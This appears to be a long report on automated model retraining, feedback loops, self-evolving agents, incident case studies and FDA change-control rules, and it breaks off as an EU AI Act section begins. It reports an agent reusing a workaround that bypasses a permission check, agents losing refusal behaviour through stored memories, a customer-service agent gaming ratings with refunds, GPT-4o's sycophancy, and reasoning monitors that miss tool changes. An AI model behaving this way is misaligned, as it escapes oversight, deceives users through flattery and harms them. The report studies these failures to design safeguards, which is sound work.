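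**Authority to refuse** depends mostly on incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit when the output they review is approved, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They offer no trial of this either, but the reasoning is strong, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on shipping models on time has a reason to approve a doubtful one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that oversight is more a problem of organisation than of interface design.

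### The case against a nominal reviewer

Even if a reviewer catches almost nothing, the approval step still takes time and money, and it gives the company someone to blame. When a harmful model gets through, the records show who approved it, even if that person had ten minutes and a report on which every figure looked fine. Bainbridge described the job of monitoring automation as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility demands. A company that can blame the approver also has less reason to fix its tests.

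On this view, money is better spent on the tests than on approvals, because work on the tests improves every later release and an approval affects only one. The system in *PinSieve* blocks any candidate that does not improve its target measures within fixed safety limits and pass a shadow run. It later analyses a sample of the cases that the live model missed, and people can use the findings to revise the policy and the training data for later releases.

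Anthropic has some evidence from real use that supports replacing manual approval with auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm. Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses each mode and what they use it for.

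The argument is strong for frequent, similar decisions with a well-defined danger, such as judging whether a command will delete files. Anthropic could build a good classifier because it knew what a dangerous command looks like. The argument is weaker for model releases, because a retrained model can be harmful in a way that nobody has written a test for. A person may also know of a new competitor, a change in the law or a faulty scanner that isn't reflected in the test data. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, and releasing a retrained fraud or sepsis model is such a change.

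An operator can test whether a particular approval step is worth the delay by planting faults and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch too few, the operator should first give them more time, a better history of the model and the right to run their own checks, then measure again. If they still catch too few, the operator should remove the step for routine retraining and have the reviewers write tests and investigate errors instead. For changes that could do severe or irreversible harm, a poor result is a reason to limit or postpone the release, because tests alone are not enough for such changes.

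## How unattended retraining can reinforce its own errors

A deployed model's decisions help produce the training data for its successor. If the model makes a mistake, that data can appear to confirm it, and when retraining is unattended, no one checks where the data came from.

### How a decision becomes training data

When a card issuer's model blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the payment was honest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because correct answers exist only for the cases that earlier decisions let through. Suppose the model blocks 100 payments, 40 of them fraudulent, and misses another 10 frauds. If the issuer's software counts every blocked payment as fraud at the next retraining, it records 110 frauds instead of 50, and the next model learns to block more payments like the 60 honest ones. If the software leaves blocked payments out, the only frauds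 left in the data are the 10 that the model missed. The next model may then rate the blocked kind of payment as fairly safe and start letting it through.

A hospital alarm can change the labels used to retrain it. The alarm warns of sepsis, doctors treat the patient early, and the sepsis never develops. The record shows dangerous vital signs followed by a good outcome, so the warning looks false. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion.

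A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. If doctors believe the prediction and give painkillers instead of treatment, the patient dies, and the next model learns from a record that confirms the prediction.

### Three retrainings of a sepsis alarm

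Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs develop sepsis if nobody intervenes, but only 10 do if doctors treat them early. An alarm sounds when the model's estimate of a patient's risk exceeds 18%, and doctors always act on it. The hospital retrains the model after every 100 such patients, either on the latest 100 or on all such patients so far.

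| Model | Risk estimate, latest patients only | Alarm | Risk estimate, all patients so far | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Yes | 40% | Yes |
| After retraining 1 | 10% | No | 25% | Yes |
| After retraining 2 | 40% | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| After retraining 3 | 10% | No | 17.5% | No |

If the model is retrained on only the latest patients, the alarm switches off at one retraining and back on at the next. Each time it is off, 30 patients develop sepsis that early treatment would have prevented. Retraining on all the data delays the failure until the third retraining.

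The 10% estimate is correct for patients whom doctors treat early, but it is a poor guide to who needs the treatment. A nurse might notice that the alarm no longer sounded for patients who used to set it off. Someone who read only the retraining report probably wouldn't, because each model fits its data well.

### What the hospital simulations found

Adam and colleagues used the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died, to simulate self-confirming predictions. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's label to death before the next update. A model that began with a false-alarm rate of 20% gave more and more false alarms over 50 updates, while its AUC stayed stable. The software reset the cut-off after each update to keep the false-alarm rate at 20%, but it calculated that rate partly from the corrupted labels.

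A model updated every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated when the labels were clean, but worse when they were corrupted. Retraining on the past year alone, which can work well after a sudden change in conditions, was among the worst choices here. Retraining on all the data slowed the damage. These results assume that doctors always believe the model. In most tests with more sceptical doctors, false alarms increased more slowly.

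Vaid and colleagues simulated the opposite error, in which successful treatment removes deaths from the records. They assumed that only 5% of the model's correct warnings of death saved a life. After one retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Because the software kept sensitivity at 90%, the model raised more false alarms, and the share of survivors it correctly cleared fell from 44% to 27%. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the published version of the study found a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

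One model can also distort the data used to train another. When a model's predictions help prevent some kidney injuries, they also help prevent some of the deaths that would have followed. A mortality model later trained on the resulting patient records lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

The direction of these effects is more convincing than their size. To simulate neglect, Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared, so successful treatment may not explain all of the lost performance. Performance varied widely from one retraining to the next.

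Retraining can improve a model when its predictions have not influenced the new data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency-department records that the model had not influenced. Retraining every half-year raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. In real hospitals and clinics, a model influences some of the data later used to retrain it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a risk score in Scotland whose developers had to train version 4 while family doctors could already see and act on version 3's scores.

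### When the loop settles down

Feedback doesn't always make a model steadily worse. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses cases such as a video platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest. The promotion itself increases watch time. In the simplest version, the prediction f changes at each retraining according to

fₜ₊₁ = (s + β × fₜ) / (1 + δ)

where s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty that the operator can set to hold predictions down.

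Suppose s is 10 minutes, β is 0.5 and there is no penalty. A prediction of 40 minutes becomes 30, 25 and 22.5 over three retrainings and eventually settles at 20. The starting error fades, but the model's own influence has doubled the watch time from 10 minutes. If β is 1.2, predictions grow without limit, but a penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at 12.5. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty makes predictions settle no matter how strong a positive influence is, provided some stable signal exists.

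The loop can still settle on an unfair ranking if the influence, β, differs between cases. Without a penalty, two equally good videos with β of 0.5 and 0.8 end up with predictions of 20 and 50 minutes. The proof requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data with its outcome. A platform that still shows every video now and then meets this condition, but a card issuer that blocks every payment of a certain kind does not.

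### Recovering the missing outcomes

A card issuer can estimate how many of its fraud blocks are mistaken by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments a month and lets 1% of them pass. If 40 of those 100 turn out to be fraud, at €95 each, the sample costs €3,800. The issuer learns that about 60% of its blocks hit honest customers, give or take 10 percentage points. At the next retraining, it can count each sampled payment 100 times to represent the blocked payments that nobody could check. Software can do all this without a person. Without the sample, people would have to rely on complaints, which miss customers who pay with another card instead of complaining.

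*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends a similar approach for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong pattern of fraud. The paper proposes picking claims at random, with probability proportional to their estimated risk, so that a claim rated at 30% is three times as likely to be picked as one rated at 10%. It also notes that comparing such strategies on real data would require a set of claims chosen for investigation at random.

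A hospital can introduce an alarm ward by ward, in random order, and use the waiting wards as a held-out group whose outcomes the model has not affected. Creating this group by ignoring random patients whom the hospital believes to be in danger would be unethical. The held-out group disappears once every ward has the alarm. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found only a handful of trials with randomised or staggered introductions. Most studies compare results before and after the model is introduced, which can't separate its effect from other changes.

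A hospital that retrains its model needs a record of which warnings people acted on. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model such a record as an extra input, but the model relied on it too heavily. They also tried removing the affected patients, which left fewer examples of the illness. Neither method fully restored performance. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every new patient whom the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. The two studies simulate opposite errors, so a hospital would have to find out which error it has before choosing a remedy.

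### Corrupted data that outlasts the attack

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, for example through false reports or fake customer feedback. If the deployed model never changes, bad inputs can cause wrong decisions only while they keep arriving, but automatic retraining makes the effect last. If a system retrains its model every month on the past year's data, one week of poisoned data influences 12 successive models. Each of those models may also help to label new cases, so the false pattern can survive after the original records have dropped out of the training data.

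Gong and colleagues describe how the same thing happens in AI agents, sometimes without an attacker. A coding agent finds a workaround that bypasses a permission check, stores it as a reusable skill and gets a high score for the task. A model trained on the agent's later work can inherit the workaround, and deleting the skill won't remove the workaround from that model. They also cite research in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data whose content did not reveal the trait, so a person reviewing the data would have found nothing wrong.

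People are likely to notice a crude attack, such as a flood of identical complaints, but a slow one can look like ordinary drift. Provenance records help with recovery. They list each training example's source, its arrival date and the model version that influenced its label. Once somebody discovers the attack, software can use them to identify the affected models, remove the bad examples and retrain from the last clean version.

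Records of where data came from are not enough on their own to reveal an attack. The operator can also limit the share of training data from any one source and delay using new data. Another check is to compare each candidate model with a reference model that was trained before the suspect data arrived and is never updated. If the two disagree mainly on cases linked to one source, the software should block the release.

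### Monitors that fail with the model

A model and its monitor can fail together if they learned from the same faulty labels.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated company's data, shows how errors can go unnoticed when a model is trained and tested on labels from the same source. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among couriers whom the company's risk software had warned but never dismissed. It trained models mainly on the software's past decisions and reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases labelled in the same way. Of 659 couriers warned earlier, the software had dismissed 203, of whom 199 were thieves, but 254 of the 456 it had kept were also thieves. The high score therefore partly measured how well the new model reproduced the old software's errors.

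The longer version of the task instructions recommended those labels, so the case doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would choose them by itself. GPT-6 Astra described the labels as proxies in its note, which might have alerted a careful reader. The model would have passed an automatic test that checked only the AUC.

Drift detectors can also miss these errors. Adam and colleagues point out that labels corrupted by a model agree with its predictions, so its measured errors may not rise. They suggest looking for results that are too good, such as a jump in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. In one test, this check detected the feedback loop after only 30 new cases, but by then the model's false-alarm rate had risen from 20% to 46%. With ten times as much original training data, the check took 20 cases, and the false-alarm rate had not risen. A real improvement could also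 trigger the check.

The problem is harder to see when the monitor is retrained as well. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for selecting updates may have changed too. For example, software that grades a model's answers may learn from answers it approved earlier. The operator can keep a frozen copy of the grader outside the retraining loop and compare its scores with those of the current version. If the scores diverge, the frozen copy may be out of date, so the operator can check both versions against randomly sampled outcomes to see which is right.

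### Agents that update their own memory and tools

Agents can change their behaviour by revising their own notes and tools, without retraining the underlying language model. Some systems also update the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

One-sided evidence can mislead such an agent just as it misleads a fraud model. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed a sample of 16,140 payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, about 5% of them fraudulent. They compared agents without a memory, agents that wrote themselves free-text lessons every week, and agents whose proposed rules had to pass a check against confirmed outcomes. The table shows the share of payments blocked:

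| Language model | No memory | Free-text lessons | Checked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 41.4% | 6.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 32.2% | 4.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 14.8% | 6.1% |

The free-text lessons helped the agents catch more fraud, but also led them to block many more honest customers. The lessons probably shifted towards more blocking because missed fraud becomes visible later, while wrongly blocked payments don't. The checked rules avoided this without human involvement. However, the software decided which blocked payments to release based on the outcomes of slightly less suspicious payments that had gone through. A random sample of blocked payments would be a more direct test.

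Agents can also lose safety behaviour learned in training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent collect strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the model's weights had not changed. In a separate test, software that optimised an agent's working steps for coding performance reduced its refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%.

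Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60. A monthly check would probably reveal the gradual decline in time, but the customer-service agent could grant many refunds before the next check.

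*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of an agent's memories was making it less safe. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% of requests at first and 51% when given memories of harmless tasks. With neutral instructions of the same length instead of the memories, it complied with 38%. The memories showed the agent how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse. All seven models became less safe, and none recovered as they gained more experience.

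Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-updating personal assistants with frozen copies of the same assistants. The updated assistants failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests and the frozen ones failed none. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched for cases in which only the updated assistant failed. Across all the cases tried during the search, the updated assistants failed 32% and the frozen ones 24%. Even this gap may be too large, since the search favoured failures by the updated assistants.

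A user might see only the benefits of the updates. In the 720 tests, the updated assistants completed 47.2% of tasks and the frozen ones 35.7%. But one assistant rewrote a tool so that it hid private details only when asked to, and a user would be unlikely to notice that change until the details reached the wrong person.

Automatic remedies help only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refused requests made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. For one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 55%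 of those caused by changed tools, because a changed tool could cause harm even when the agent's reasoning looked harmless.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an updated agent with a frozen one on tasks neither has seen. To test safety, the operator can give both agents a fixed set of harmful requests after every stored change, and automatically undo the change if the updated agent refuses fewer. The set should also include harmless requests, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

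## Incidents in which automated changes or warnings failed

Most evidence about unattended retraining comes from simulations, because companies rarely publish what went wrong in live systems. Four well-documented failures show how parts of the monitoring and retraining loop break in practice, though none is a documented case of a model retraining itself and going into service without human involvement.

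These incidents are better evidence about releases, warnings and overrides than about models that learn from their own mistakes. Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 involved an ordinary software release and no machine learning. Cloudflare's failure involved input files that its software automatically released for a bot-detection model, but no retraining. OpenAI did retrain GPT-4o, partly on users' ratings, but people decided to release the result. At Zillow, managers raised the prices that a model and its human checkers had proposed.

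### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure at Knight to Power Peg, code that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete. Nobody retested the code, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

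In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing an order flag that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, technicians installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth server. The staging did not expose the mistake, presumably because no live order carried the flag until the programme began on 1 August.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". The emails named the right piece of software, but Knight had not designed them as warnings and staff generally did not read them.

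When the market opened, Knight's eighth server started trading and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and another $3.15 billion of unwanted short positions. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades, but exceeding it had no effect because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. Senior staff saw them building up on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits, gave no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. One trading group elsewhere in the firm already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much.

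Nobody had written down when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted repair made the failure worse because it reversed only half of a two-part change. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

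According to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, trading limits and incident response. The SEC criticised Knight for repairing earlier faults too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

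### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects traffic for other companies' websites. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the features the model uses. Software regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

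Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account on the day of the failure. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the model's feature file to return duplicate entries. The model used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.) When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

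| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | People start to investigate |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the file is the cause |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the release of new files and finish testing an old one |
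| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The automated test detected the failure in three minutes, but people took another two hours to find its cause. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database answered. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence. The gradual update made the fault harder to diagnose and did not contain it, because every bad file still went to every machine.

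The limit of 200 was sensible, but exceeding it had severe consequences. The software needed a fallback, such as rejecting the new file and keeping the last one that worked. An older version of the traffic software did not crash, but it gave every request a score of zero, an error that a check for crashes alone would have missed. Customers who used the scores to block bots then blocked many real visitors.

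Cloudflare plans to check its own generated files as strictly as files from customers, add more switches that can turn a feature off everywhere, and review how each part of the traffic software behaves after an error.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

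OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy after an update to too much reliance on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that in part of the training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

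The candidate did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures for such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the same kind of feedback helped both to train the candidate and to judge it, much as the old risk software's labels did for the courier model in *Argo-Bench*.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but it had no test for it in the release process and had not told the testers to look for it. The people deciding on the release approved it because the figures were good, despite the testers' vague unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

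By Sunday, users' reactions and internal measurements had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the worst behaviour. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates.

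### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018. Its programme, Zillow Offers, renovated the homes and resold them for a small profit. Software estimated what a home would be worth in a few months, and people checked the estimates. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that there were more than 100 pricing analysts. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow gradually scaled back human checks to make offers faster.

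Zillow wanted its profit or loss per home to stay within two percentage points of breakeven. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, quotes an executive who called this range a "guardrail". In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made a profit of 5.76%. Exceeding the range was also a problem, because Zillow's offers were so low that many owners sold elsewhere, and it was behind on its target for purchases. House prices had risen faster than its model predicted.

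Managers responded by raising the offers. Parker and Putzier describe automatic add-ons, one of which could increase a price by as much as 7%. They report that analysts who were supposed to confirm prices were routinely overruled, because the system raised whatever they suggested. Some employees complained in meetings and on the company's messaging system, but managers mostly left their concerns unaddressed or told them the model was working as intended.

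Analysts could still propose a price, but their figure no longer determined the offer. The ruling also describes a programme, launched in February 2021, that made initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert. The ruling summarises the shareholders' allegations, which the court had not tested at that stage.

In the summer, house prices began rising much more slowly. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company's own account to the Supreme Court, acknowledges that its earlier adjustments "began to overshoot the mark" and put purchase prices above later resale prices. The adjustments may also have corrected for something the model was already learning, since in June Zillow had released an upgrade that let its home valuations react faster to the market.

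Zillow could tell whether it had paid too much for a home only when it resold it, so feedback on its pricing arrived late, as it does in card fraud detection. The median time from purchase to sale was about 50 days for homes sold in March and had risen to 84 days by October. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, which is more than three purchases for each sale.

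Zillow stopped making new offers in mid-October 2021 and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying programme. Zillow Group said in its *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that it expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million and expected a further loss of $240 million to $265 million. The company also cut a quarter of its workforce.

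The chief executive of Redfin, a competitor of Zillow, said that his company began lowering its offers in March because it expected price growth to slow (RealTrends, 2021). In June it started to assume that homes would lose value before it could list them. Its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price. He was speaking to investors in the week of Zillow's failure and had reason to stress his own company's caution, but the figures suggest that it was possible to foresee the slowdown.

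The lawsuit continues. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal against letting the shareholders sue as a group (*Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

### Would a person or an automatic check have done better?

These four incidents became public because the safeguards failed. Cases where a reviewer or software prevented a disaster seldom lead to an SEC order, so the four cannot show which kind of safeguard works more often. A reader can still ask what could have stopped each failure.

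| Incident | Duration of the main harm | Would human approval have prevented it? | A suitable automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Only if the reviewer had compared all eight servers | Stop the router when it trades more than customers ordered |
| Cloudflare | 3 hours | No, with a new file every five minutes | Reject an oversized file and keep the last good one |
| GPT-4o | 4 to 5 days | People did approve it | A sycophancy test, which somebody first had to write |
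| Zillow | 4 to 5 months | Probably, if the analysts' prices had been binding | Pause buying when asking prices fall below purchase prices |

The SEC concluded that a second technician could have found the server missed in Knight's release. That is true, but software is better suited to comparing the code on eight servers because it will do it every time. A manager who only signed off on the release would probably not have noticed the problem. Once trading began, a person was also too slow. If the loss had grown evenly, five minutes of deliberation would have cost about $50 million.

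However, people had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. A proper warning to a named person could have worked, especially if the router had stayed disconnected until that person replied.

Cloudflare generated as many as 288 files a day, and nobody can review that many usefully. An engineer could have reviewed the change to the database permissions, but would have had to know that a query in another system relied on the old behaviour. Loading each file on a few machines first would have been a better safeguard. A one-minute test would have exposed the crash and left the file fresh enough to use. The test would also have needed to check the scores to catch the zeros that the older software produced.

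At Zillow, another approval by senior managers would have changed little, since they wanted the higher offers. It was the analysts who had useful doubts. The largest add-on to their prices, 7%, was about equal to the loss Zillow later expected on each home, so buying at the analysts' prices might have brought many of those purchases close to breakeven. More owners would have refused the lower offers, which would also have reduced the company's exposure.

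An automatic limit could have helped without waiting for resales. In October, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, examined hundreds of Zillow's public listings and found two-thirds priced below what the company had paid, by 4.5% on average. Zillow set those asking prices, so its software could have made the same comparison every day. An expiry date on the add-ons would have been even simpler, and managers would have had to justify them again as the market cooled. Neither safeguard would have worked if the managers trying to meet the purchase target could switch it off.

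The GPT-4o case is the hardest to judge because human approval failed, but the only sign of trouble before the release also came from people. A test for sycophancy would probably have been more reliable than a tester's unease, and OpenAI could have written one because it already knew about the risk. Nobody can write a test for a fault they haven't thought of, so in those cases a tester's impression may be the only warning.

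Whether such an impression should block a release depends on how often testers are right. OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt slightly off but caused no trouble. If testers object to every second update, an automatic veto would stop much of the company's work. A short delay is easier to justify, and testers could use it to find examples of what bothers them and turn those into a test. The company should also record how often testers' objections prove right, as it would for automatic warnings.

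## What regulators require when a model changes after approval

Product approval traditionally assumes that the product will stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. A model retrained every month doesn't fit that assumption. If each retraining needed a new application, the maker would have to either wait for the regulator each time or leave an outdated model in service.

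Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have reached a similar compromise. As part of the original approval, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and the tests they must pass. It can then make those changes without further approval, but other important changes need a new review. Reviewers therefore approve a procedure as well as a model, and patients' safety depends on whether that procedure is sound and whether the maker follows it.

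### The three parts of an FDA change plan

In the United States, the advance description is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, so a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application. Makers don't have to have a plan, and the FDA's advice on writing one is not binding. The current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It has the same three parts as the version of December 2024, which the FDA wrote for devices that people update and for devices that update themselves:

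- The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on new patients to improve accuracy. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release. It includes the acceptance criteria, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and shows how the protocol deals with the risks.

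In a webinar on the December 2024 version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials described a device that highlights possible cancers in live images. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, provided sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. The retrained software processes images 20% faster and is statistically equivalent to the original in accuracy, so the maker records the change and releases the software. Later the maker wants to use the software with a different dose of the imaging drug. That change needs a new application because it isn't in the plan and could affect safety.

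The rules also offer some protection against small losses that add up over many updates. In the impact assessment, the maker should compare each changed version with the unchanged device. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, and they must compare it with the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under its plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after it has been through a later review. But the maker writes the impact assessment before any retraining, so the acceptance test should also compare each retrained version with the original device.

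### Automatic updates and new applications

A plan may allow software to install retrained models by itself, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The plan should state which changes are automatic and whether they apply to every device or only at some sites. At the webinar, FDA officials said automatic changes add complexity. They suggested that makers set limits, or "guardrails", on these updates and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. They did not rule out retraining without a person involved. Makers must still follow quality-system rules, which require them to review and approve changes to a device's design, so they remain responsible for what the software installs.

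To find out whether a change needs a new application, the maker first checks whether it is on the plan's list, and then whether the maker carried it out by the planned methods and met the planned criteria. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 version includes a flowchart for the decision. There are three outcomes:

| The change | What the maker must do |
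|---|---|
| Is in the plan and followed it | Record it and release it |
| Is in the plan but did not follow it | Probably submit a new application |
| Is not in the plan | Submit a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

If a maker departed from the plan by releasing a candidate that had failed its acceptance test, the FDA could treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and go to court to have it seized or its sale stopped. Discarding the candidate carries no such risk, because the plan doesn't require the maker to make the changes it allows.

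Changes to the plan itself generally need a new review too, so a maker can't quietly relax an acceptance criterion after several candidates have failed it. This is probably the scheme's most valuable protection.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted how many makers use the scheme. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the study's finding that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The first came in the third quarter of 2023. Fibresolve's update under such a plan is therefore unusual.

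Makers of the other 751 devices can still make minor changes without a new application, but significant changes need one. Each retraining that could significantly affect safety therefore has to go back to the FDA, which makes a monthly schedule impractical. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. They found that makers with different levels of experience could obtain a plan, and concluded that the barriers are still unidentified.

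The researchers also found that 90% of the plans reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. All four appeared for 72%, so about 12 devices were missing at least one. The missing part may be in the maker's confidential application, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can't check it.

Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% used a message in the software's interface. A nurse on a busy ward is much more likely to notice the message than the changed labelling or instructions.

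### Frozen devices in China

China seems to be stricter about devices that learn. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes the 2022 review guideline from the National Medical Products Administration, the country's medical regulator. The guideline covers a device from the first requirements and data collection through design and testing to software updates. Makers must report false-negative and false-positive rates. If the algorithm is a black box, they must also analyse how its performance varies with factors such as the scanner and the type of disease.

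China's regulator is generally understood not to let a device learn while it is in clinical use. If so, the maker can retrain the model and put the new version through the rules for software updates, but the hospital's copy stays unchanged until that process is complete. This lets somebody test each new version and reject it before hospitals use it. But a hospital with unusual patients or equipment must wait for the maker, whereas an American plan can allow automatic retraining for a single site.

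### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU AI Act

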